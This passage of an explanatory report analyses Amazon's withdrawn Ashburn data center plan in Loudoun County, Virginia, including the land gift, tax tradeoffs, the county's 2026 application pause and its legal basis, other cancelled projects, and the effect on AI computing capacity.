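| The county's market value for the campus in 2026 | $1.7 million | $42 million |
| The stated value of the gift | $2.6 million | $65 million |
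| Amazon's purchase price | $3.5 million | $88 million |

Amazon almost certainly paid more for the campus for the chance to build data centers there. An appraiser who assumed homes or public buildings would value the land lower. Amazon's purchase also included six buildings, and the 25 acres may have few or none of them. The county's figure may be low because assessors value thousands of properties at once and tend to lag behind a rising market. No published account explains who arrived at $65 million or what use they assumed.

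The $88 million is the better measure of what the gift cost Amazon. Its value to the county depends on the price of another site that would suit an arts center and a sports building. If the county would never have bought such a site, the gift is worth less to it than either number, because the county can't spend land and will have to pay for the buildings. Public land isn't taxed, so the county also gives up about $520,000 a year in tax on property worth $65 million.

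The gifts come to $70 million, including the $5 million for affordable housing. Data center taxes of $17 million a year from 2033 would have added up to more than that by the end of 2037, and would have continued for as long as Amazon kept the buildings running.

### Whether the new homes would pay for themselves

The 97 acres that Amazon will keep could hold roughly 1,000 to 2,000 homes. If those homes matched the county's median sale price, their owners would pay $6 million to $12 million a year in real estate tax. Apartments and "attainable" homes would bring in less. A household with two cars worth $30,000 each would also pay about $1,800 a year in vehicle tax at the 2027 rate, for a total of roughly $7,900 per median-priced home.

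Shops would help only a little. At Rizer's average assessed value for retail space, $213 per square foot, 100,000 square feet of shops would generate about $170,000 a year in real estate tax, plus sales tax.

Schools are the main cost. The school system has an operating budget of $2.1 billion for fiscal 2027 and expected 80,201 students in 2026, so it spends about $26,000 per student. Apartments and townhouses have fewer children than detached houses, and 0.4 students per home is a reasonable guess for a mix of the two. At that rate, schooling would cost about $10,500 per home each year. The state pays part of that, but little of the $7,900 would be left for police, fire stations and parks. The homes might break even, but they are unlikely to produce a surplus near $17 million.

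Data centers, by contrast, need few services. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers. In Loudoun, data centers pay about $26 in taxes for every dollar of local services they use, according to *Virginia data centers supported 78,140 jobs and $31.4 billion in economic output*, from the Northern Virginia Technology Council (NVTC), an industry group. This ratio leaves out costs such as noise, but even if the true ratio were half as large, the four buildings would have been far more profitable for the county than homes.

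New residents also need school buildings, roads and libraries. Loudoun estimates this one-time cost with "capital intensity factors," which it uses as a guideline in rezoning negotiations with developers, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Growth forecasts help guide Loudoun's long-term planning*. A 2024 proposal recorded by VPAP (the Virginia Public Access Project) set the factor for one type of home at $106,900, based on 3.84 residents at $7,139 each for county facilities and 1.13 schoolchildren at $70,500 each.

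A household that size suggests a large detached house. With 2.3 residents and 0.4 students per home, the same unit costs come to about $45,000 per home, or $45 million to $90 million for the whole site, a range that includes the $65 million gift. Proffers often go toward such costs, so Amazon may ask the county to count the 25 acres toward them. If the county agrees, part of the gift will replace something the county could have gotten from a homebuilder anyway.

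Falling enrollment strengthens the financial case for the homes. The school system expects 77,360 students by 2031, about 2,800 fewer than in 2026, according to WTOP's *Staffing, future construction could be limbo* (2025). Homes on the campus would add perhaps 400 to 800 students. If nearby schools have room, the county may not need to build another one, and each added student would cost less than the average of $26,000 per student. Some of these students may also come from families already living in the county.

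The county has reasons to want housing even if it earns no money from it. In February 2026, Loudoun had only about one month's supply of homes for sale, and Rizer cites an estimate that a quarter of the county's households can't afford basic living costs.

### How much the county should depend on data centers

People who want Loudoun to rely less on data centers mostly worry that the tax revenue from them will stop growing. Loudoun Coalition calculates that data centers supply 69% of the county's new tax revenue in fiscal 2027, and it expects the construction boom to end. If the county has planned its spending around that growth, it would then have to cut services or raise taxes on homes.

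The revenue is also hard to predict because so much of it depends on when a few companies buy computers. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* describes a year in which the county overestimated its income when companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly because of problems with the power grid. The county's estimate for the next year was too low. By 2023, long-term projections for 2024 through 2026 were almost $500 million below those of two years earlier, according to Loudoun Coalition's *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023). In hindsight, the lower projections were too pessimistic about the longer term, given that revenue reached $1.2 billion in fiscal 2026.

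The supervisors created a reserve in 2023 to cover such shortfalls, with a goal of holding 10% of a year's data center taxes. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports that the fund had $80 million and that the county was considering a proposal to add $47.7 million. Together, those amounts would cover a 10% shortfall for about a year. If the shortfall lasted longer, the county would have to raise the real estate tax rate by at least four cents to replace the money, which would cost the owner of a $760,000 home more than $300 a year.

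State taxes are another risk, and the county can't control them. Virginia's latest budget agreement includes a tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on data centers, according to Howard, who heads the Loudoun Chamber of Commerce and opposes it. For a campus drawing 120 megawatts around the clock, the tax would be about $11.6 million a year. According to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*, Supervisor Laura TeKrony wants the state to phase out the industry's sales tax exemption as well. Either measure would give companies a reason to build elsewhere.

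The best argument for data centers is that Loudoun has nothing to replace their tax revenue with. From 2021 to 2023, the taxable value of its data centers rose from $7.6 billion to $18.4 billion, while that of its offices stayed at about $2.4 billion. Homes' share of the tax base fell from 81% in 2007 to about half in 2024, so less of the burden now falls on homeowners when the county needs more money. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Royal Examiner that Loudoun is a good example of using data center taxes "to lower burdens on households." Prince William County seems to be following Loudoun. In its proposed fiscal 2027 budget, it projects $549.7 million from data centers, about 28% of general fund tax revenue, according to Potomac Local (2026).

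Most of the danger in depending on data center revenue comes from how the county spends it. Turning data centers away would reduce that dependence but make the county poorer. Spending the revenue on one-time costs lets the county keep the money without needing it every year, and Loudoun has started to do this. Its latest six-year construction plan uses $1.25 billion of local taxes, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier, and borrows only slightly more than that plan did. But the fiscal 2027 budget adds 188 permanent positions, which the county will have to pay for whether or not the boom continues.

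The campus's $17 million would have added only about 1.4% to what data centers already pay the county. Loudoun Coalition puts the growth in those payments at 14%, or roughly $170 million, for fiscal 2027, so the county expects to gain about ten times as much that year without the campus.

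## Loudoun's pause on new applications and the dispute over older ones

On July 22, 2026, six days before Amazon filed its site plan, Loudoun County's supervisors voted to prepare a countywide pause on data center applications. They adopted the pause on November 17, four weeks after Amazon withdrew the plan. Because the process began in July, the October agreement can't have caused it. Amazon's purchase of the campus may have helped prompt the pause, since Juli Briskman, who proposed it, represents the area. But the reasons she gave publicly concerned the whole county, and she had been seeking tighter rules for years.

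### The July vote and the new standards

Briskman's motion passed 6-1. It directed staff to study a pause on processing all data center applications, including those for substations, until the county finished updating its zoning standards, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026) reports that the proposal also included site plans, so it would have covered by-right projects. Staff had until September 15 to return with a proposal and a legal analysis.

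The update is the second phase of a longer revision. The first produced the March 2025 rule requiring special exceptions for new data centers. The second covers where data centers and substations can go, how tall and noisy they can be, and how much parking they need. It also covers batteries and on-site power generation, such as the gas turbines in Sterling. Staff originally aimed for a final vote in December 2026 but warned that extra work sessions could push it into 2027, according to Clifton, in *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*. The county now expects to finish in spring 2027.

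Without a pause, the supervisors would have to decide applications under standards they were about to replace, and companies would have a reason to file before the new standards took effect. Briskman also said residents had been "begging us to do something," according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center* (2026). She acknowledged that the industry's taxes had helped pay for schools and housing, but said the county had come to rely on them too much.

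The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned the supervisors in November that an abrupt change of course would create uncertainty, provoke lawsuits and disrupt investment plans. That is a fair complaint from companies that have already spent money on an application. But the supervisors could refuse most new data centers even before the pause, so for most applicants it means a longer wait for a decision that was already uncertain.

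### What the November pause covers

The supervisors adopted the pause 7-1, with one abstention. News outlets disagree about what it stops:

- Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, describes a pause on applications.
- Cornfield (2026), in *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects*, writes that the supervisors voted to delay approvals.
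- ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian summary of a Data Center Dynamics report, says the county will stop accepting new applications.
- EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026), which links to the county's own notice, says the county is suspending the processing of "legislative" applications.

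EcoPortal's version is probably the most accurate, because it uses the county's own term for applications that need a vote of the board. It also fits the advice of the county attorney, Leo Rogers, who had warned in July that a pause likely could not cover projects that staff approve. On this reading, the pause works as follows:

| Project | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| New data center that needs a rezoning or special exception | The county stops processing the application |
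| New substation that needs the board's approval | The same, unless the board makes an exception for grid reliability |
| By-right data center | Staff continue to review the site plan |
| Data center that already has its approvals | Construction continues |

The pause stops review, and therefore approval. It's less clear whether a company can still file an application and wait.

The pause is 12 months long counted from its official start, but 10 months counted from the vote, which explains the two figures. ServerNews reports that the supervisors backdated it to September 15, 2026, and that it ends in September 2027. Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026) links to an earlier story that describes the pause as lasting "up to" 12 months, so the supervisors may be able to end it sooner if they finish the standards in the spring. Any applications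 that pile up will take several more months to review.

Including substations makes the pause much broader, because it can hold up an approved data center that still needs one. ServerNews counts 33 pending applications:

- 10 for data centers alone
- 10 for a data center and a substation together
- 12 for substations that are not solely for grid reliability
- 1 for a substation that is solely for grid reliability

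Only the last clearly fits the exception, although the supervisors could decide that some of the mixed projects qualify too. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the pause applies to all 33 or only to applications filed since September 15. The supervisors approved the Golden substation on November 5, after the pause's official start date but before they adopted it, so the vote doesn't settle the question.

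### Whether a Virginia county can pause applications

Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a county has only the powers the state has granted it, expressly or by clear implication. The state lets counties zone land and decide applications, but it is much less clear that they may stop deciding applications for a year.

Loudoun County once told residents that its board had no legal power to impose a moratorium on new applications. In an undated message written after it adopted its new ordinance in December 2023, the county said state law requires the board to consider each rezoning or special exception on its merits. An applicant who sues over the pause will almost certainly quote this message.

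Rogers gave similar advice in July. According to Venable, he told the supervisors that moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, such as when Virginia Beach delayed building permits during a water crisis. He also said that the Supreme Court of Virginia had ruled against them in general. He probably meant *Board of Supervisors v. Horne* (1975), in which the court held that Fairfax County had no power to suspend the filing of site plans and subdivision plats. An owner is entitled to approval of a plan or plat that meets the rules. Leaving site plans out of the pause therefore made it much easier to defend.

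The county's best argument is that nobody has a right to a rezoning or a special exception. By adopting the pause, the supervisors have postponed their decisions for a fixed period while they finish a revision that was already under way, and have not refused any application. They could also compare the strained power grid to Virginia Beach's water shortage, but that would be less convincing because their stated reason for the pause is to complete the revision, and Dominion can already make new customers wait for power.

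The state's 12-month limit for deciding rezonings weakens the county's case. If someone files in October 2026 and the county does nothing until September 2027, it will have about a month left for staff review and two public hearings. The county could avoid this by refusing to accept applications, so that the 12 months never start, but that would look more like the blanket prohibition it told residents was illegal.

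Other Virginia governments have reached different conclusions about moratoriums. Stafford County officials said in July that one was not legally feasible and continued to process 11 data center applications, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications as State Budget Fight Looms* (2026). Fluvanna County had approved a moratorium in September 2025, and Chesapeake voted in July 2026 to delay applications for eight months. These examples show that pauses are politically popular, but they are weak evidence that Loudoun's is legal, since none of the accounts mentions a court ruling.

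A court may never rule on Loudoun's pause either. Most applicants will probably wait instead of suing, because a lawsuit could easily take longer than the pause, and the company would still need votes from the supervisors it had sued.

### The 23 grandfathered projects

The supervisors are separately disputing projects they exempted from the March 2025 rule. The exemption passed 5-4, with Briskman, Michael Turner, Sylvia Glass and Laura TeKrony opposed, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Board of Supervisors passes data center zoning amendments*. Among other conditions, it requires applicants to "diligently" pursue approval, Virginia Business reports.

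Briskman and TeKrony proposed to end this arrangement for the 23 projects that companies had not yet built. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data* describes the proposal as an expiration date for the plans, while its *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* reports that the two supervisors wanted the projects to go through the same hearings and final vote as new ones. The descriptions are compatible, since a project whose exemption expired would need a special exception. The proposal would not necessarily have halted all 23 projects, because county supervisors could still have approved some of them.

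The first article is wrong that the projects were grandfathered "before a moratorium on data centers took effect." The county had no moratorium at the time, and the companies were exempt from the special exception rule. Turner counted 24 applications in March 2025 but has since given the number as 22.

On September 1, 2026, the supervisors delayed the vote and asked the county attorney for a legal opinion. They planned to return to the proposal on October 6, but the published accounts don't report what they decided. ServerNews wrote on November 20 that the exemptions were still in place and that the county might still end them. If all four supervisors who opposed the exemption in 2025 still do, they need only one more vote.

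The strength of an owner's claim would depend on how far the project has gone. An owner with a rezoning for a specific data center, or an approved site plan, may have a vested right. Loudoun acknowledged in a message to residents that the board can't interfere with such rights. State law keeps an approved site plan valid for at least five years, so the county could not simply set an earlier expiration date.

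An owner whose site plan is still under review has a weaker case, because filing a plan doesn't create a vested right. The owner could argue that the 2025 exemption was a promise by the county, and that it kept spending money because of that promise. The county would answer that the exemption only let staff continue their review and didn't approve any particular building. Both arguments are plausible, which helps explain why the supervisors wanted legal advice before they voted.

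A single deadline for all 23 would therefore be riskier than a case-by-case review. Under the diligence condition, the county could more safely end the exemption for any owner that had let its application sit. Those owners would have the most trouble showing that they had relied on the exemption, though this approach would remove fewer projects than Briskman and TeKrony wanted.

The supervisors also disagreed in early 2025 about the legal risk of the special exception rule. According to Blue Ridge Leader's *Supervisors vote to move forward with data center zoning changes*, one worried that the board would "get sued," but Phyllis Randall, the chair, said she was unconcerned.

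### Lawsuits over two denials

Key (2026) reports in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* that Quantum Park LLC and Ox LLC have sued the county over the denial of two separate applications. Neither suit is about the pause or the 23 projects. Voltgrid News, citing Loudoun Now, reports that the companies are seeking $334 million in damages and that the county cited a strained grid when it denied the applications.

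The companies are asking for more than a quarter of what data centers pay the county in taxes each year, but they may not receive it. Virginia courts usually uphold a board's decision on a rezoning or special exception if reasonable people could disagree about it. Even a company that wins is more likely to get a new decision than money.

The companies could argue that Dominion and the state's utility regulator are responsible for the grid, and that it was not the supervisors' role to refuse a project because of it. The county's position would be stronger if it also had reasons specific to each site, as it may have had for Quantum Park. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Loudoun Updates* (2025) describes Quantum Park as a plan to put data centers and a substation on open space and a stormwater pond at the front of a former Verizon campus.

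These suits concern a different power from the one the county used in November. The supervisors considered the two applications before denying them, as the county's message says the law requires. If they lose anyway, they will have reason to worry about the pause, but a win would not establish that they can decline to consider applications at all.

### What companies can still build

Construction will continue during the pause. Companies can finish buildings that already have permits and start others under earlier rezonings or special exceptions. The 23 grandfathered projects can also go ahead if staff approve their site plans and the supervisors leave the exemption in place. Any that need a new substation may still have to wait.

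Older approvals have kept data center construction going since Loudoun ended by-right approval in March 2025. County staff counted about 46 million square feet of data centers built or with building permits in February 2025, according to Virginia Business. By October 2026 the county's total was 56.5 million. The two counts may not include exactly the same buildings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A one-year pause is likely to have its main effect several years later, when buildings approved in 2027 would have opened.

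### Whether the pause would have stopped Amazon

The pause would probably have had little effect on Amazon's plan if the company had not withdrawn it. Amazon had filed a site plan for staff to approve, not an application for the supervisors to vote on, and had done so seven weeks before the pause officially started. The version of the pause that Briskman proposed in July included site plans, but Rogers had advised that the county likely could not stop them.

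The pause would have applied to Amazon if it had lost the argument over by-right approval and applied for a special exception. Amazon would also have needed the board's approval for a substation. Either approval might have had to wait until September 2027 or somewhat longer. The delay would have mattered little, since construction might not have started until 2031 anyway.

The new standards could have mattered more than the pause. Through a special exception, the supervisors could have held Amazon to stricter limits on noise and height. But if Amazon was right about the 1972 ordinance, most of the new standards would not have applied to the campus.

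The pause shouldn't delay the rezoning that Amazon promised in October, because that application will be for housing and other uses rather than data centers.

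## Other withdrawn data center plans and the effect on AI computing

Three other data center plans in Virginia and Maryland ended in July and August 2026, each on more land than the Ashburn campus. Amazon kept a fourth project, which it changed to address an objection.

| Plan | Size | Legal position | Main opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashburn campus, Loudoun County | 4 data centers on 122 acres | Disputed right to build without a vote | County officials | Amazon withdrew in October |
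| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 3 data centers | County commissioners in favor | Residents and primary voters | Amazon withdrew in August |
| Digital Gateway, Prince William County | 37 data centers on 2,100 acres | Rezonings approved in 2023, then voided in court | Residents, through lawsuits | The developer QTS dropped its appeal in July |
| Dulles South, Prince William County | 1,940 acres | No right to build | County supervisors | The supervisors refused it in July |
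| King George County | More than a dozen data centers on 869 acres | Vested rights that the county recognizes | A state senator, over groundwater | Amazon gave up a well permit and kept the campus |

### Two plans that had the county's support

In Calvert County, Amazon had the political support it lacked in Loudoun. It planned three data centers on the grounds of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, and the county commissioners backed the project before residents learned of it in February, according to WCBM's *Amazon abandons Calvert County data centers after community pushes back* (2026). The county then put up a website and held meetings with Amazon's staff, but opposition kept growing. In the June primary, voters defeated three commissioners who had opposed a moratorium on data centers, and Amazon withdrew in early August.

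Amazon cited business considerations and denied that politics had influenced the decision. This is probably not the whole explanation, since three commissioners had just lost their primaries in a campaign where the project was a major issue. The statement may still be literally true, because a hostile county government is also a business risk. In Loudoun, where Amazon had an agreement to announce and other land to protect, the company credited the community for its change of plans.

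The Digital Gateway, next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, had even more official support. Prince William County approved its rezonings in 2023. Opponents then filed two lawsuits arguing that the county had not properly advertised the public hearings. A judge declared the rezonings void, and the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed in March 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan*). The county had spent about $1.7 million defending the project when its supervisors gave up in April. QTS dropped its appeal on July 2 (Soisson, 2026, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*).

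The lawsuits challenged the notice given for the hearings, so the county could in principle have advertised new hearings and voted again. But by 2026 it no longer wanted to defend the first vote, let alone hold a second. Loudoun must also follow state notice rules when it rezones the Ashburn campus for housing, and a mistake could give opponents of the homes the same grounds to sue.

### Prince William's refusal and its new rule

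Dulles South had the weakest legal position of the five. The land, on the Loudoun border, is zoned for agriculture and forestry. The developer, Sanders Lane Assemblage I LLC, asked the county to amend its general plan to designate the land for industry. The supervisors unanimously rejected the amendment on July 7, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). Williams describes this as a rezoning request, but the rezoning would have come later. An owner has no right to a change in a general plan, so the developer had little basis for a lawsuit.

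On September 22, the same supervisors voted unanimously to cut back by-right approval. Since 2016 the county had allowed data centers without special permission inside a Data Center Opportunity Zone. The vote shrinks that zone, and new data centers outside it will generally need a special use permit, which works much like Loudoun's special exception. The change does not affect data centers already built, under construction or operating under an existing site plan. Companies can probably still build by-right in the remaining zone. Lewis writes in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that by-right approval has ended "countywide," but the permit requirement she describes applies only outside the zone.

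The supervisors also rejected a Dominion Energy substation on Vint Hill Road that night. Prince William had been the obvious alternative for companies that could not build in Loudoun, and Amazon bought the Devlin land there in 2025. With Loudoun's pause also in force, a company that loses a site in either county will struggle to replace it in the other unless it already owns land with approvals.

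### The campus Amazon changed and kept

In King George County, Amazon had applied to renew a permit to pump up to 6.4 million gallons of groundwater a year from the Potomac aquifer. State Senator Richard Stuart urged regulators to refuse, because the state had just warned in a report that groundwater east of Interstate 95 was running short. Regulators had also told the county to rely less on the aquifer, and Stuart estimated that switching to river water would cost $70 million to $100 million.

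Amazon agreed to look for other sources of water and began withdrawing the application, as All Virginia News reported in *Amazon changes course on water use for King George data center campus* (2026). Amazon gave up little, since the water was for employees and landscaping rather than cooling, and 6.4 million gallons a year is about what 175 people use at home. The aquifer's largest industrial user has a permit for a thousand times as much.

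Stuart objected to one source of water, so Amazon could satisfy him without giving up a building. In Ashburn, Supervisor Juli Briskman and economic development director Buddy Rizer objected to any data centers on the site, which no design change would have resolved. Amazon also held recognized vested rights in King George, though part of that project is still in court.

### Built Together

Amazon has also said that Loudoun will be a focus of Built Together, its community spending program. The company has given "tens of millions of dollars" to a foundation for Virginia's community colleges. At eight colleges near its data centers, including Northern Virginia Community College, the money will pay what eligible students still owe after federal and state aid. It covers fees, books, exams and equipment such as steel-toed boots, for students in fields including healthcare, IT and the skilled trades.

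The scholarship fund will benefit students whatever happens to any data center, but it is less promising as a way to win over neighbors. Patti Stueckler, who won a nomination for Calvert County commissioner, told 7News in a story republished by WCBM that she doubted any future proposal there would be acceptable. She did not want to lose a thousand acres of forest. Brittany Baker of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network wants a moratorium across Maryland until the state has written regulations. Neither was commenting on Built Together, but a scholarship fund would not address the loss of forest or the lack of regulations.

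The sums are also small for Amazon. In February the company planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, double the previous year's amount, according to CIO Dive (2026). A $50 million gift would equal about two hours of that spending. The 25 acres Amazon promised Loudoun have a stated value of $65 million, so the county probably got more by bargaining over one site than it would from the program.

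### How many projects local opposition has stopped

Three organizations publish national counts, and they don't count the same things:

- Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Its researchers continuously survey public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a total of at least $260 billion for the first nine months of the year, about half of it from July through September.
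- Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, counts projects that opposition blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75, worth about $130 billion. The second quarter had 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).
- Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects stopped by community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, as Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports. They were worth about $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew five, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*.

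Heatmap's count is the best measure of projects that will not go ahead as planned, because it leaves out delays and covers most of 2026. Data Center Watch's list includes delayed projects, which may still open late. Adding its two quarterly totals could also count a project twice if it was delayed in the winter and blocked in the spring.

The definitions explain most of the disagreement about the first quarter. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) found only 20 cancellations in that quarter, worth $41.7 billion. The definitions don't explain why Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Heatmap may have found more cases or put higher values on them, and one or two very large projects can change a quarterly total by tens of billions of dollars.

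Johnson's article also gives the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as "$271 million." This is almost certainly a mistake for $271 billion, since the third quarter alone accounted for $64 billion. An earlier report from the same company, Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), had already put the total at $137 billion to $172 billion by May.

The numbers are well above last year's, though they have not risen every quarter. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025. The first quarter of 2026 alone came close to that value, and the second quarter's total was about half the first's.

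The dollar values are much rougher than the number of projects. Amazon withdrew the Ashburn plan in October, too late for any of these totals, but its value would depend on what a tracker counted. The price of the land was $427 million, and adding the buildings and a full set of AI servers might bring the value to more than $4 billion. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

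### Why the totals overstate lost computing

Developers announce far more data centers than they build. Early in 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate found that at least 16 gigawatts of capacity were planned worldwide for that year, but only 5 were under construction, according to Latitude Media (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. Much of that capacity could not have opened on time even without local opposition. For 2027, companies had announced 21.5 gigawatts and started building about 6.3, according to Futurism, which attributes the gap to shortages of transformers, circuit breakers and batteries.

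Data center projects also face financial problems. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that 47 large projects had fallen through in 2026, partly because of high interest rates. Analysts at the equity research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned data centers feasible.

An announced figure is also usually the most a site could hold after many years of construction. A developer may pursue several sites for one customer, in which case losing one does not harm the customer.

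The projects in Heatmap's first-quarter count would have used at least 3.5 gigawatts, or about one gigawatt for every $12 billion. At that rate, $260 billion of cancelled projects would have used about 22 gigawatts. If Bernstein's 35% applies to them, opposition stopped roughly 7 or 8 gigawatts of data centers that companies would otherwise have built. The loss could be as low as 2 or 3 gigawatts if the later projects' values include servers, which cost more than the buildings.

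Even the low estimate is a lot of computing. Sightline described the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 as nearly triple what companies built in 2025, which implies that they added about 6 gigawatts worldwide that year. But the cancelled projects would have opened over many years, and some of that capacity will open elsewhere.

### Where refused projects go

Some developers move their projects elsewhere. Delays can endanger a project's financing or push the developer toward friendlier places, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction, according to figures from the real estate firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). That fits the idea that projects are leaving Virginia, but Dominion's long queue for power explains it at least as well as zoning does.

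Amazon is still trying to build beside nuclear plants. It plans a campus in Somervell County, Texas, next to the Comanche Peak plant, with dedicated lines to a substation on the site. Amazon does not link the campus to Calvert Cliffs in its description, so it may be an additional project rather than a replacement.

How easily a project can move depends on what it is for. Companies can train AI models almost anywhere with enough power, because a few extra milliseconds of delay to users don't matter for training. But a cloud region needs its data centers fairly close together. If Amazon wanted the Ashburn buildings for its Northern Virginia region, it would have to replace them nearby, perhaps on the Devlin land or one of its other parcels in Loudoun.

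Developers also have fewer places to build. In November, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans on data centers, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026), an AFP story. Data Center Watch (2026) observes in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments increasingly act before any company has proposed a data center. About three-quarters of Maryland's residents live in places with moratoriums, by the Chesapeake Climate Action Network's count.

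Other developers make concessions, which don't always work. The developers of a one-gigawatt project near Port St. Lucie, Florida, offered to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings back far enough that drivers couldn't see them. They lost a planning board vote anyway and withdrew in February 2026.

Delays can also lead developers to cancel projects. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a developer dropped a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina after zoning changes pushed back construction. A company can earn very roughly $10 million a year from each megawatt of AI computing it rents out, so a year's delay to a 120-megawatt project on an otherwise ready site would cost it more than $1 billion in revenue.

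Amazon lost much less than that in Ashburn, because it could not have started building until the university left. Its main loss is on the land. If it sold the remaining 97 acres at the county's valuation of $1.7 million an acre, it would recover about $165 million of the $427 million it paid. At $2.6 million an acre, the value placed on the donated land, it would recover about $250 million. With the $5 million housing payment, its total loss would be roughly $180 million to $270 million, which is at most half a day of its planned capital spending.

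### What the Ashburn buildings would have added

The four buildings would have equaled about 1.4% of Loudoun's data center floor space. Amazon has not published their power capacity, but 120 to 240 megawatts is a typical total for four buildings of this size. That might have supported 60,000 to 120,000 current AI chips, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including its share of networking and cooling.

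The campus would have been a substantial data center but a small part of the industry. CBRE counted 10.9 gigawatts of rental data center capacity in the main US markets in the first half of 2026, and the campus would have added 1% to 2% to that. Its share of all data center capacity, including space that isn't for rent, would have been smaller. Building and equipping the campus for AI might have cost $4 billion to $9 billion over several years. That is 2% to 4% of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses and other projects.

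Amazon has much larger plans elsewhere in Virginia, where it has invested more than $190 billion since 2010. The King George campus could hold at least three times as many data centers as the Ashburn plan. The Devlin land could hold about three times as much floor space as the Ashburn plan, if Amazon acquired a proportional share of the building allowance there.

The cancellation has almost no effect on AI computing before the early 2030s, because Amazon would probably not have opened the buildings until 2032 or 2033. The company has about six years to find room elsewhere for the same servers.

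The effect of a refused site on the world's supply of AI computing depends on what is scarcest. If chips or transformers are in short supply, a company that loses one site will install them at another, and the total hardly changes. If sites are scarce, each refusal reduces the supply until someone finds a substitute. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley sees the accumulation of local decisions, which federal policy can't reach, as the main constraint. The bank projects a gross power shortfall of 38 gigawatts for US data centers from 2026 through 2028. Only 1.4% of rental space in the main US markets is vacant.

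Sites with power are the scarcest, and the Ashburn campus had no power lines that could serve a large data center. The Texas site is next to a nuclear plant, so losing it would set Amazon back much further than losing the Ashburn campus.
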